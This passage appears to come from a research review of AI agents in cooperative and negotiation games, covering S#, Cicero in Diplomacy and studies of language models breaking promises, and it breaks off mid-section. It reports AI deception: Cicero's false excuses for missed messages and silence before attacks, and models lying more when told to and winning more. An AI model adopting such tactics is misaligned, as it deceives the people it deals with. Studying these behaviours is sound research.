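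The punishers also might not keep punishing. Sanctions disadvantage the agent that imposes them, and it may do better by leaving others to deal with the offender. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so further learning could erode the cooperation. They suggest that playing several games with the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, might help.

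The experiment shows that an agent with no concern for honesty can benefit from keeping nearly all of its agreements, provided that most of the other agents reliably punish it for breaking one. But the researchers wrote the rules for retaliation and promise-keeping rather than having the agents discover them through self-play, and the Learned Deviator had only two thresholds to tune. Every agreement also had an exact meaning, and the software could detect any breach. No people played in any of these games. Human allies may disagree about what someone promised, and they may also have to judge whether a free-text message is truthful.

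### An algorithm that cooperated with people

People cooperate more with a partner that reciprocates. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), the odds that a participant would cooperate were 2.5 times as high with a partner that played tit-for-tat as with one that chose at random. The odds were almost as high with a partner that always cooperated as with the tit-for-tat partner, so the threat of retaliation was not the only reason participants cooperated.

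*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 existing algorithms to find one that could build a cooperative relationship in many different games. An algorithm called S++ did consistently well when paired with the others. Algorithms that minimise regret, the basis of the best poker programs, did poorly. S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself within relatively few rounds. But when it played four repeated games with people, they reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People playing each other also often failed to cooperate.

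The researchers then added messages. The new version, S#, works as follows:

1. From the rules and payoffs, it calculates a set of ready-made strategies. Some propose a joint plan and punish a partner who departs from it, one guarantees a minimum payoff, and one is a simple learner.
2. It sets aside any strategy that couldn't earn its aspiration level, $\alpha$, the average payoff it currently regards as achievable.
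3. Among the rest, it looks for strategies that fit the plan its partner last proposed.
4. It picks one, sends messages from a fixed list that describe what it intends to do, and follows the strategy for $m$ rounds.
5. It moves its aspiration towards $R$, the average payoff it actually received, with $\alpha\leftarrow\lambda^m\alpha+(1-\lambda^m)R$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it adjusts. Then it returns to the second step.

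In the last of three studies, 66 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games with S# or with each other, without knowing which. Without messages, neither kind of pair cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation for both. People rated S#'s messages about as useful as those from human partners, though S# sent more threats and expressions of hate and less praise. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person.

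Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs of people. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two human habits. Many people defected after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable number didn't do what they had said they would. S# usually did what it said it would because its messages came from the strategy it was about to follow. The researchers estimate that people would have done nearly as well as S# if they had been as honest and loyal.

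S# is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with people without imitating them, but not that self-play is enough to produce such an agent. S# adapted to each partner within a single series of rounds, rather than developing through millions of games against copies of itself. Its designers also supplied the English messages, their meanings and the strategies that punish betrayal, all of which an agent trained from scratch would have to discover. Both players chose from the same short list of messages in small two-player games, which left little room for misunderstanding.

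### When people know it is a machine

The participants in that study didn't know whether they were playing with a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this matters. In the experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without messages, with either another person or S++. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

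People cooperated in 46% of their decisions when their partner was really S++ and in 41% when it was really a person. These figures count one player's choices, so they can't be compared directly with the rate of mutual cooperation in the earlier study. The gap grew during the game because cooperation between people declined, while S++ kept its partners cooperating at a steady rate.

But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which eliminated S++'s advantage. The difference was not significant in the first round but was in the second and third, whatever the partner had done so far. The gap did not disappear with experience, and it also appeared when human partners were labelled as bots. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made no noticeable difference.

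S++'s own learning may have reduced cooperation. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

Disclosure doesn't always have this effect. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (2023), groups of people shared resources in networks that included bots, and labelling the bots made no significant difference to the groups' wealth or satisfaction. The labelling test involved only 128 people, and the task was quite different from a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

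*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original question by testing agents based on GPT-4 that could write their own messages. In the experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. In the main condition, the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. The agents were not trained for the game, only told to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Fair agents were told to care about both sides' results but put their own slightly first.

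Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with both selfish and cooperative agents, even though the cooperative agents kept every promise and the students rated them more trustworthy than human partners. Fair agents occasionally broke an agreement, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result.

Wang and colleagues found that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation, and the three types of agent also differed in many other ways, including what they wrote. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent should break a few promises to earn respect. The students broke agreements more often with every type of agent than with other people. They never met the same partner twice, so the agents couldn't retaliate.

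## Can a strong Diplomacy player be honest?

Unlike the agents Kramár and colleagues studied, people negotiate in ordinary language, which gives them many more ways to mislead an ally. They can hint at a plan they don't have, leave out important information, or stop replying. Cicero, an agent Meta introduced in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary language and did better than most of them. Its developers nevertheless describe it as largely honest.

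### How Cicero turned a plan into a message

Cicero's language model learned to negotiate from 12.9 million messages that people sent on the website webDiplomacy. If it had only learned to imitate these players, it would have imitated their lies too. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained it to write messages that fit a given plan, which they call an intent. An intent lists the orders the sender and recipient will probably give if they say nothing more to each other.

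The messages on the website came without intents, so the researchers had to infer them. They couldn't just look up the orders that players gave at the end of the turn, because a player might have lied or had a change of mind. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they dealt with this:

1. For each turn, they used a dialogue model to estimate how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
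2. They trained a second model on the remaining turns to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation.
3. To label a message, they showed this model the conversation up to that point, and added a line from each player saying "I've entered those orders". The model then predicted what the two would do if they had just reached an agreement.
4. They trained Cicero's dialogue model to reproduce each human message from its label, the board and the earlier conversation.

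On a small test set, the labels matched what the messages proposed 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

During a game, Cicero repeated the following cycle:

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and from its own conversations, using the planning method that Diplodocus used.
2. It chose the best orders for itself.
3. It looked at the orders its partner might plausibly give and picked the ones that would help Cicero most.
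4. The dialogue model drafted messages to fit both sets of orders.
5. Filters rejected bad drafts, and Cicero sent one that passed.
6. After every message it sent or received, Cicero calculated its plan again. At the deadline, it played the latest version.

In one test position, Cicero played England. It asked France for support when it planned to land its own army in Belgium, and offered France support when it planned to help France move into Belgium.

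Messages from other players also changed Cicero's plans. In another position, Cicero, playing France, had just offered England a truce, and its next move depended on England's reply. When England agreed to leave the Channel if Cicero's fleet withdrew, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would leave, and withdrew its fleet. When England replied that it couldn't trust Cicero, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first. When England accepted but also asked Cicero to move two armies away, Cicero withdrew its fleet and kept the armies where they were. Cicero estimated what a person would do after such a conversation, and whether that person would gain by doing something else. It had no separate system for detecting lies.

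Filters rejected many of Cicero's draft messages. A set of 16 programs, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53% of drafts in the tournament games. Another filter rejected about 19% of drafts in live games because they made Cicero's planned orders look less likely. A third estimated how the recipient would react to each draft. If eight drafts differed enough in their expected effect on Cicero's score, it discarded the worst three. This last filter was meant to stop Cicero from giving away too much, for example by telling a neighbour about an attack, and did not check whether the drafts were true.

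### What self-play contributed

Human-anchored self-play, in which the copies exchanged no messages, trained only the parts of Cicero that judge positions and propose strong orders.

Leaving out the messages created a problem, because people who have talked coordinate their orders. In human games, England's order to support France's army from Burgundy into Belgium tends to come in the same turn as France's order to move it there. A model that predicts each player's orders separately misses this correlation. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore anchored self-play to a model that predicts all seven players' orders together. The copies then coordinated somewhat as people do after talking, even though they exchanged no messages.

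Copies of Cicero did exchange messages in some other games, but the researchers used those to build and check the filters. The dialogue model never learned from whether a message helped Cicero win. The bargaining agents of Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, learned to feign interest in worthless items because training rewarded whatever words led to a higher score. Cicero's honesty therefore isn't evidence that self-play produces honest negotiators. It learned its language from people, and the researchers built in the connection between its words and its plans.

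### Forty games in a fast league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after eight game years. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and its gains lowered its opponents' scores. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share of the points. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

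These were short games with little time to talk. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero pass as human, since people also make odd mistakes when rushed. They expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder, because players go into more detail.

### Honest but unreliable

Suppose Cicero, playing England, promises to support France's move to Belgium but then helps Germany instead. It lied if it was already planning to help Germany when it made the promise, but if it planned to support France and switched after a better offer, it was unreliable rather than dishonest.

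Cicero's design prevented most lies about the current turn. It calculated one set of orders for itself and used it both to write messages and to play. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", but acknowledge that it risked revealing plans to an enemy. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop Cicero, gave Dharna and colleagues a strategic reason for this choice. A player loses some trust with each lie, so lying only works if it is rare.

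The dialogue model didn't always follow the plan. Experts on the research team picked 126 interesting positions and judged 93% of the model's unfiltered messages in them to be consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw only the conversation. Ordinary positions may have been easier. In five games that an early version played against people, 20 of its 1,013 messages contradicted the plan. The researchers then tuned a filter on those messages, and it caught 65% of them. At that rate, fewer than one message in a hundred would still have contradicted the plan, though 20 mistakes are a small sample.

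Changes of plan are harder to assess. When Cicero chose its final orders, it weighed their expected score against a human anchor, as in piKL, with $\lambda=0.003$. The anchor predicted what a person would do after the same conversations. This favored orders that kept Cicero's promises, because people usually keep theirs.

Suppose 95% of people who had promised France this support would give it and 5% would support Germany. The anchor then favours keeping the promise by $0.003\times\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx0.009$, or about 0.9 percentage points of the final score. If supporting Germany would gain Cicero more than that, it breaks its promise. The calculation leaves out the trust Cicero would lose. Bakhtin and colleagues say Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's orders and did not model their effect on relationships over a whole game.

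### Silence, excuses and promises about next year

An ally also needs to know when plans change, and Cicero often didn't say. According to Zijlstra, once Cicero had settled on a plan that another player would dislike, it usually stopped writing to that player. The filters rejected its drafts, which were honest about the plan, because sending them would have hurt its position.

His explanation doesn't quite match the supplement by Brown and colleagues, in which the filter for harmful messages discards only the worst three of eight drafts. Other filters may have rejected the rest, or the program that controlled when to send messages may not have sent one. Either way, the other player got no message warning of the attack.

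Cicero would then often start the next turn by apologising that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. This was untrue, since Cicero recalculated its plan after every message it received. Zijlstra thinks the language model picked up the excuse from people, who often say something like it after a silence. He recalls that it worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. The player would often forgive the move as a mistake and keep working with Cicero, which by then was in a much better position.

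Cicero's honesty thus depended on what it was talking about:

| Subject of the message | What the message was based on |
|---|---|
| Cicero's orders this turn | Its actual plan when it wrote the message |
| Its orders in later turns | A prediction of what a person would do |
| Its past behaviour and its reasons | What people tend to write in such a situation |

The middle row matters a good deal for alliances. Cicero planned its own orders only for the current turn. To save time, it filled in the next turn's orders with a model that imitates people. If it told Italy that they would attack Turkey together next year, it had not decided whether it would do so. It would be an exaggeration to call such a promise a lie, but Italy had little reason to rely on it.

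The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", because the language model made up details about its personal life and earlier games. But an apology for missing a message contained nothing obvious to block.

Cicero's makers could reply that no Diplomacy player owes an enemy a warning, and that people who consider themselves honest also keep quiet before an attack. They could add that the excuse imitated a human habit and had no scheme behind it. This is a reasonable defense of the silence but a weaker one of the excuse, which was false and helped Cicero, and which the other player could not check. "Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero said about its current orders, but it is a generous description of everything else Cicero said.

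### Did talking make Cicero strong?

If Cicero won for reasons other than negotiation, its wins don't show that honest negotiation wins games. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether negotiation was the reason with 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, four copies played without messages and three could talk to one another. Depending on the game, these three had full natural language, only messages about game actions, or random messages taken from old human games.

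Talking made little difference. Players who could send the most useful kind of message, restricted to game actions, gained an estimated 0.2 extra supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while those playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more. The interval is consistent with a modest benefit, and copies that already predict one another well may have less to discuss than people do. But negotiation clearly wasn't what separated strong positions from weak ones in these games.

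Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they were planning to give. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if a human player later gave an order that another player had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to do something and then didn't. This included players who changed plans without telling anyone, so a player could be honest by the standard of Cicero's makers and still count as deceptive here.

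Cicero won nearly every game, including games with top players. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so one of them would have won about 59% of games by chance. The researchers found it less persuasive and less deceptive than people, and they describe its messages as transactional. Cicero mostly used messages to arrange moves, while strong human players build alliances.

These results support the makers' claim about honesty, since Cicero came out as less deceptive than people even under a stricter definition. However, the researchers used software to turn messages into promised orders, and it scored only 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well it recovers a sentence's meaning, so it will have missed some promises and misread others.

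People could also reliably tell which players were Cicero, though nobody in the 2022 league seems to have noticed during play that it was an AI. The researchers had asked participants to look out for AI players this time, which probably explains much of the difference.

### How often do people lie?

A player who never lied would be unusual in Diplomacy, but people believe most of what they say in the game. In the 24 mixed games, the human players labelled each message as they sent it, and they marked 318 of 7,395 (4.3%) as lies. The researchers adapted their definition of a lie from earlier work by Peskov and colleagues, who told players that lying typically means saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener. The researchers broadened this slightly, so players also marked hedging and anything else they felt was deceptive.

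People may not admit to every lie, even to researchers, so the true figure could be higher. Rare lies can also matter. If a player sends 100 messages in a game and four are lies, all four may go to the same ally just before an attack.

The players marked 1,167 messages from others as lies, far more than the number of lies they admitted to sending. This suggests that an honest agent will still have trouble getting people to believe it. It doesn't show that people are too suspicious, because the players were also judging messages from Cicero.

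*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated positively with gaining supply centres in the same year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). A program using these labels correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres in about 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

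These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains. Players who are doing well may have more allies to talk to, and all eight tactics were more common among players who wrote more. Li and colleagues suggest that discussing specific moves is a sign of real cooperation because it takes effort and reveals information. But a liar can also propose a detailed plan, and the detail may make the lie more convincing. None of the eight labels records whether a message was true.

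### Language models with no Diplomacy training

General-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy without the large archive of human games and the purpose-built planner that Cicero needed. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) wrote software that describes the board in text, lists the legal orders and passes messages between players. With this software, even a 24-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, can finish a game.

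In a test of promise-keeping, four models each played France in eight games against other language models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises France made, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises (35.2%), and Kimi K2 broke the largest (51.2%). The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

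| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Models often break promises about joint attacks, and these made up almost twice as large a share of Kimi K2's promises as of Gemini's. But this explains only a small part of the gap in how often the two models broke their promises. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

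Duffy and colleagues think the table shows that the models understand strategy, since they mostly keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that limit their freedom. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, while a support order fails unless it matches the partner's move exactly. A model that promises support but writes the order wrongly breaks its promise without deceiving anyone, and between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid in the researchers' main benchmark.

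The judging is also uncertain. The researchers checked it by running three copies of GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, which gave the same answer for 84% of 50 messages. This measures how consistent GPT-4o is, not how often a human expert would agree with it. These figures are therefore better evidence that the models were unreliable than that they were dishonest, and they can't be compared with the 4.3% of messages that people labelled as lies.

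### An alliance game with people

It is easier to tell a broken promise from a botched order in a simpler game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. On their turn, they can send troops to strengthen another player and hold one private conversation of up to eight messages, but no agreement is binding.

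Forty university students and staff played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with a model from a pool of six in the person's place. They also separately tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the pool.

| | People | Pool of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
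| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference between people and the whole pool could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, though, people are significantly less reliable than the models in general.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the pool did but sent deceptive messages in more of its negotiations. A player can keep a promise not to attack while lying about its secret goal or about what another player has said. A partner who judges the model only by whether it keeps its agreements will overestimate its honesty.

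O'Neill and colleagues identified deception by comparing what a model told other players with its private written reasoning. Human players leave no such record, so the table has no figure for them. A model's written reasoning may also omit some of what led to its decision, so the real rate of deception could be different.

### When a broken promise does no harm

An experiment can separate lies from changes of plan by recording each player's plan first. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language models play six small games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately wrote down its intended action and announcement. The models then made their announcements in turn and chose their actions. If a model's announcement differs from its intended action, it has misstated its intention. If the two match but the model then does something else, it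 has changed its plan.

When all five players were copies of the same model, the share of announcements they broke ranged from 0% to 98.6%, and much of this variation depended on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, but it broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everybody loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had planned over 90% of the breaks in advance. By contrast, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and the rest seem to have been reactions to what the others announced.

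One of the games shows that a count of broken promises can be misleading. Five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' cost. Each scores 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. GPT-5.2's copies broke 96.7% of their announcements, ordered the expensive meal every time and scored 2. Llama 4 Maverick's copies broke 98.4%, but they announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged 2.99, almost the best possible result for the group.

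Behaviour could also change quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the diners' game and only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. A single-round test would have made it look thoroughly dishonest.

When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. The resulting payoff gaps reached 5 points, appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Models that are used to one another's habits can get by with announcements that mean little. A newcomer who takes the announcements at face value, as a person easily could, may do badly.

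### Does skill require deception?

Duffy and colleagues' results give only limited support to the claim in Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* that the models that did best in one Diplomacy contest learned to lie, deceive and betray. Their two highest-scoring models were Kimi K2, which broke half of its promises in the promise test, and OpenAI's o3. Other players generally stayed on good terms with o3 even when it had a large army, which wasn't true of Kimi K2. The two scored about the same in games with messages, but o3 was clearly ahead in games without them.

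The researchers suggest that o3's good relationships held it back because it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, loyalty is a disadvantage in the game. But an equally possible explanation is that Kimi K2 gained more from negotiating. The researchers also didn't measure how often o3 kept its promises, so its good relationships don't show that it was honest.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill and colleagues tested this more directly by telling a model to deceive others where necessary. The share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Telling the model to drive a harder bargain instead raised its win rate to 30.9%, as did telling it to ask for more military support. The differences between these three results are too small to mean much, so a player could apparently gain about as much by negotiating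 better as by lying more.

The opponents in that test were all language models, which accepted most proposals without a counter-offer. People were more inclined to haggle, and they might also catch more lies or hold a grudge for longer. Lying may therefore help a player less against people than it did against these models.

Cicero is still the best evidence that an agent can play Diplomacy well against people without lying about its current orders. But it also went quiet before attacks, made false excuses and dropped promises when a better option appeared, so its results don't show that a player can be open and loyal and still win. They also provide little evidence about an agent that wins mainly by persuasion, because Cicero's strength lay in its tactics.

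Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that a future agent could use dialogue more strategically if it considered how its messages affect relationships over a whole game. It would then have a reason to protect its reputation for honesty, which Cicero lacked. It could also work out when to sacrifice that reputation, much as the Learned Deviator saved its rare betrayals for when they would benefit it most.

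## Does the answer change when self-play starts from a language model?

Agents that invent their own language have no reason to arrive at English, but a language model starts with it. In pretraining, before its first game, it learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing, so it shares a vocabulary with its future human partners. That writing also exposed it to many of their customs, such as answering an offer with a counter-offer. Because many kinds of people produced the writing, the model can imitate many kinds of character.

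In preliminary tests, Liao and colleagues gave a model sample negotiations in which both players revealed exactly what each item was worth to them. The model copied this behavior and revealed its own item values in every game, whether or not this helped it. Their main experiment with Deal or No Deal therefore used no examples.

Although GPT-3.5 can write fluent English, two copies with no training on the game reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games. They often invented items that weren't in the pool, lost track of what the items were worth, or entered a division that contradicted the one they had just agreed on.

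### Ten rounds of Deal or No Deal

In each round, the model trained on the dialogues that scored above average in 500 games with a copy of itself. In the original version of the game, the average score started at about 0.4 points. Item values are whole numbers, so any deal that earned a player points was above average. The first rounds therefore taught the model to complete a deal, even a bad one. Once the average had risen, the model trained only on dialogues that ended in good deals.

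Liao and colleagues trained separate models for the semi-competitive game (each player earns its own points), the cooperative game (both earn the pair's total) and the strictly competitive game (each earns its own points minus the other's). They then invited 60 online workers to play the semi-competitive and cooperative games with models from different stages of training, and collected 1,175 dialogues. They paid the workers mostly by the point, which gave them a reason to bargain seriously.

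| Game | Partner | Score before training | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive | A copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Semi-competitive | A person | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative | A copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Cooperative | A person | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The highest possible averages in self-play were 7.5 in the semi-competitive game and 15 in the cooperative one. In the cooperative game, the untrained model did fairly well with people because they helped it, for example by telling it which items to enter. People had less reason to help in the semi-competitive game.

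This result is much better than earlier self-play results would lead one to expect. The model saw no human games of Deal or No Deal during training, and nothing penalised it for drifting from human usage, yet most of what it learned with its copies also worked with people. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may not have been enough for the copies to become too used to each other. Scores with people in the cooperative game give this some support, since they peaked before the tenth round and then began to fall.

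The researchers also tried training GPT-3.5 first on 300 of the human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues had collected. This model scored 4.8 with people, about as much as the other model achieved through self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. When the researchers used dialogues written by GPT-4 instead, the score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds and fell to 3.6 in the third. These swings may be partly chance, because the 1,175 dialogues were spread across about two dozen versions of the model. Still, self-play seems to have helped about as much as a few hundred human examples, and the two together did somewhat better than either alone.

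### More deals, not better ones

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching agreement more often. The share of semi-competitive games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Dividing the average scores by these shares gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after.

Liao and colleagues checked this by measuring the correlation between the number of training rounds and the model's score with people. It was 0.29 across all semi-competitive games but −0.04 when they left out games without a deal. More training made no visible difference to how good the model's deals with people were.

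The deals didn't become more efficient either. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither player could gain without the other losing. In semi-competitive games with people, 67% of deals were Pareto-optimal before training and 64% after. The share of all such games that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal rose from 8.9% to 49.0% because more games ended in a deal.

The model did learn to play by the rules. Before training, it submitted something invalid in 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones, and in 22% of cooperative games it made five errors in a row, which ended the game with no points. After training, it made errors in fewer than 1% of games.

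The two objectives also changed how the models wrote. Semi-competitive dialogues became shorter and used a smaller vocabulary, perhaps because long arguments often ended without a deal and so dropped out of the training data. Cooperative dialogues became much longer, as the models told each other exactly what everything was worth. This worked between copies, but people sometimes didn't finish reading the long messages and then entered the wrong items. That may be one reason why the cooperative model reached a deal in 91.0% of games with a copy of itself but only 64.0% with a person.

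GPT-3.5 had a lot of room to improve at following the rules and finishing games. Without this training, GPT-4 scored 4.3 in semi-competitive self-play and 8.8 in the cooperative game. A newer model that already follows the rules has less to gain from learning to finish a game, so further training is more likely to change how it bargains.

### Fewer contradictions, but more honesty?

Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 flag three kinds of message in self-play dialogues: false statements about what an item was worth to the player, proposals that were impossible with the items available, and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. In semi-competitive games, the share of messages flagged fell from 27% before training to 6% afterwards. In cooperative games, it fell from 24% to 4%. The researchers conclude that being mostly honest and accurate can be a reasonable strategy even when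 interests partly conflict.

The fall is large, but it doesn't measure honesty alone, because the count includes mistakes as well as lies. Someone who offers three hats when there are only two, for example, has probably made a mistake. Flagged messages were almost as common in the cooperative game, where players have no reason to deceive each other, which suggests that many were mistakes. GPT-4's verdicts also matched the researchers' own on only 92 of 100 messages, so an estimate as low as 4% or 6% is rough.

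The count would also miss the tactic that the 2017 bargaining agents learned, asking for worthless items and conceding them later, because a model can do this without stating a false value. All the dialogues in this test were between copies of the model, so the figures don't show how honest it was with people.

### When the players are pure rivals

About 95% of the strictly competitive model's preliminary games with people ended without agreement, and training did not significantly improve its performance against GPT-4.

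Part of the reason is that one player's gain in this game is the other's loss. If a deal gives one player 3 points, the other gets −3 and would have done better to refuse. Sensible players therefore have little to discuss, and few games produce a dialogue worth learning from. Liao and colleagues had to loosen their filter to also include games in which the players agreed on a split that gave both zero points.

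With so few successes, training reinforced an accidental habit of entering the items that the other player should receive instead of the model's own. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that she gets two hats and a ball, while he gets a book and two balls. If both are copies of this model, Ann enters a book and two balls, and Ben enters two hats and a ball. The entries add up to the whole pool, so the game accepts them. But if Ben is a person, he enters his own book and two balls. Ann enters the same items, so the entries conflict and the deal fails.

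This is an arbitrary convention like those that separately trained Hanabi agents develop, and the model learned it while still negotiating in English. Pretraining makes such conventions less likely because it starts the model near human habits, but it doesn't prevent them. A model can pick one up in a part of the game where human writing offers little guidance, such as the format of a final entry.

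In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examine another way self-play between rival language models fails. They trained small models on three games that always end in a win, a loss or a draw. In one, players trade resources, and whoever has the more valuable collection at the end wins. In another, each player has a secret word and tries to trick the other into saying it.

A single model played both sides. Training made its actions in a game more or less likely according to their advantage,

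$$A_p = R_p - b_p,$$

where $R_p$ is the result for the player in role $p$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and $b_p$ is a running average of results in that role. If the first player wins every game, then $R_p$ and $b_p$ are both 1 for the first player and both −1 for the second. All the advantages are zero, so the model stops learning, even though it may be playing badly. In the trading game, the model's reward in self-play grew with ordinary training while its win rate against a fixed outside model, Gemini 2.0, fell.

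Wang and colleagues detect such a standstill in two ways. They compare a fast-moving average of results with a slow one, because the two come together when nothing is changing. They also measure how varied the results are with

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 3}\sum_{o}p_o\ln p_o,$$

where $p_o$ is the share of games with result $o$. $H$ is 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 if every game ends in the same way. With 98% draws, 1% wins and 1% losses, it is about 0.1.

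When both signs indicate a standstill, the program changes $b_p$. It moves $b_p$ towards the highest value the fast average has reached for the most common result, and towards the lowest for rarer results. Suppose the highest value is 0.3, the lowest is −0.2, and nearly all games are draws. If $b_p$ moves all the way to these values, a draw has an advantage of −0.3 instead of about 0, and a rare win has an advantage of 1.2 instead of about 1. The model becomes less likely to repeat what led to the draws and more likely to repeat what led to the win.

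With this method, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the largest models have, won 32% of trading games against three outside models, compared with 21% for the best alternative. The method keeps self-play going, but it trains the model to beat the other side. In the trading game, a player gains nothing from a deal that helps both sides equally, and the secret-word game directly rewards trickery.

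### A Diplomacy player paid by the message

Diplomacy gives a language model many more ways to win than a bargaining game does. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two large runs in which the language model Qwen3-235B learned full-press Diplomacy by reinforcement learning. Its reward had several parts:

- 1 point for each supply centre gained, and −1 for each one lost
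- 0.2 points for each centre above its starting number, paid repeatedly during the game
- 0.02 points for each message sent in a movement phase, and −0.05 for each one sent in other phases
- −0.1 points for each badly formed command.

The model played each starting situation 16 times. Its advantage in game $i$ was the game's total reward minus the average for the group,

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}R_j.$$

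Training made everything the model wrote in an above-average game more likely, whether or not it had contributed to the result. The training did not penalize moving away from the original language model, so it was not the kind of human-anchored training that produced Diplodocus and Cicero's strategy.

The training was almost certainly not self-play either. Yan and colleagues do not name the other six players, but Good Start Labs, where three of the researchers work, describes a model in *Diplomacy RL* with the same base model, reward and length of training. That model always played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast, an xAI language model that did not learn during training.

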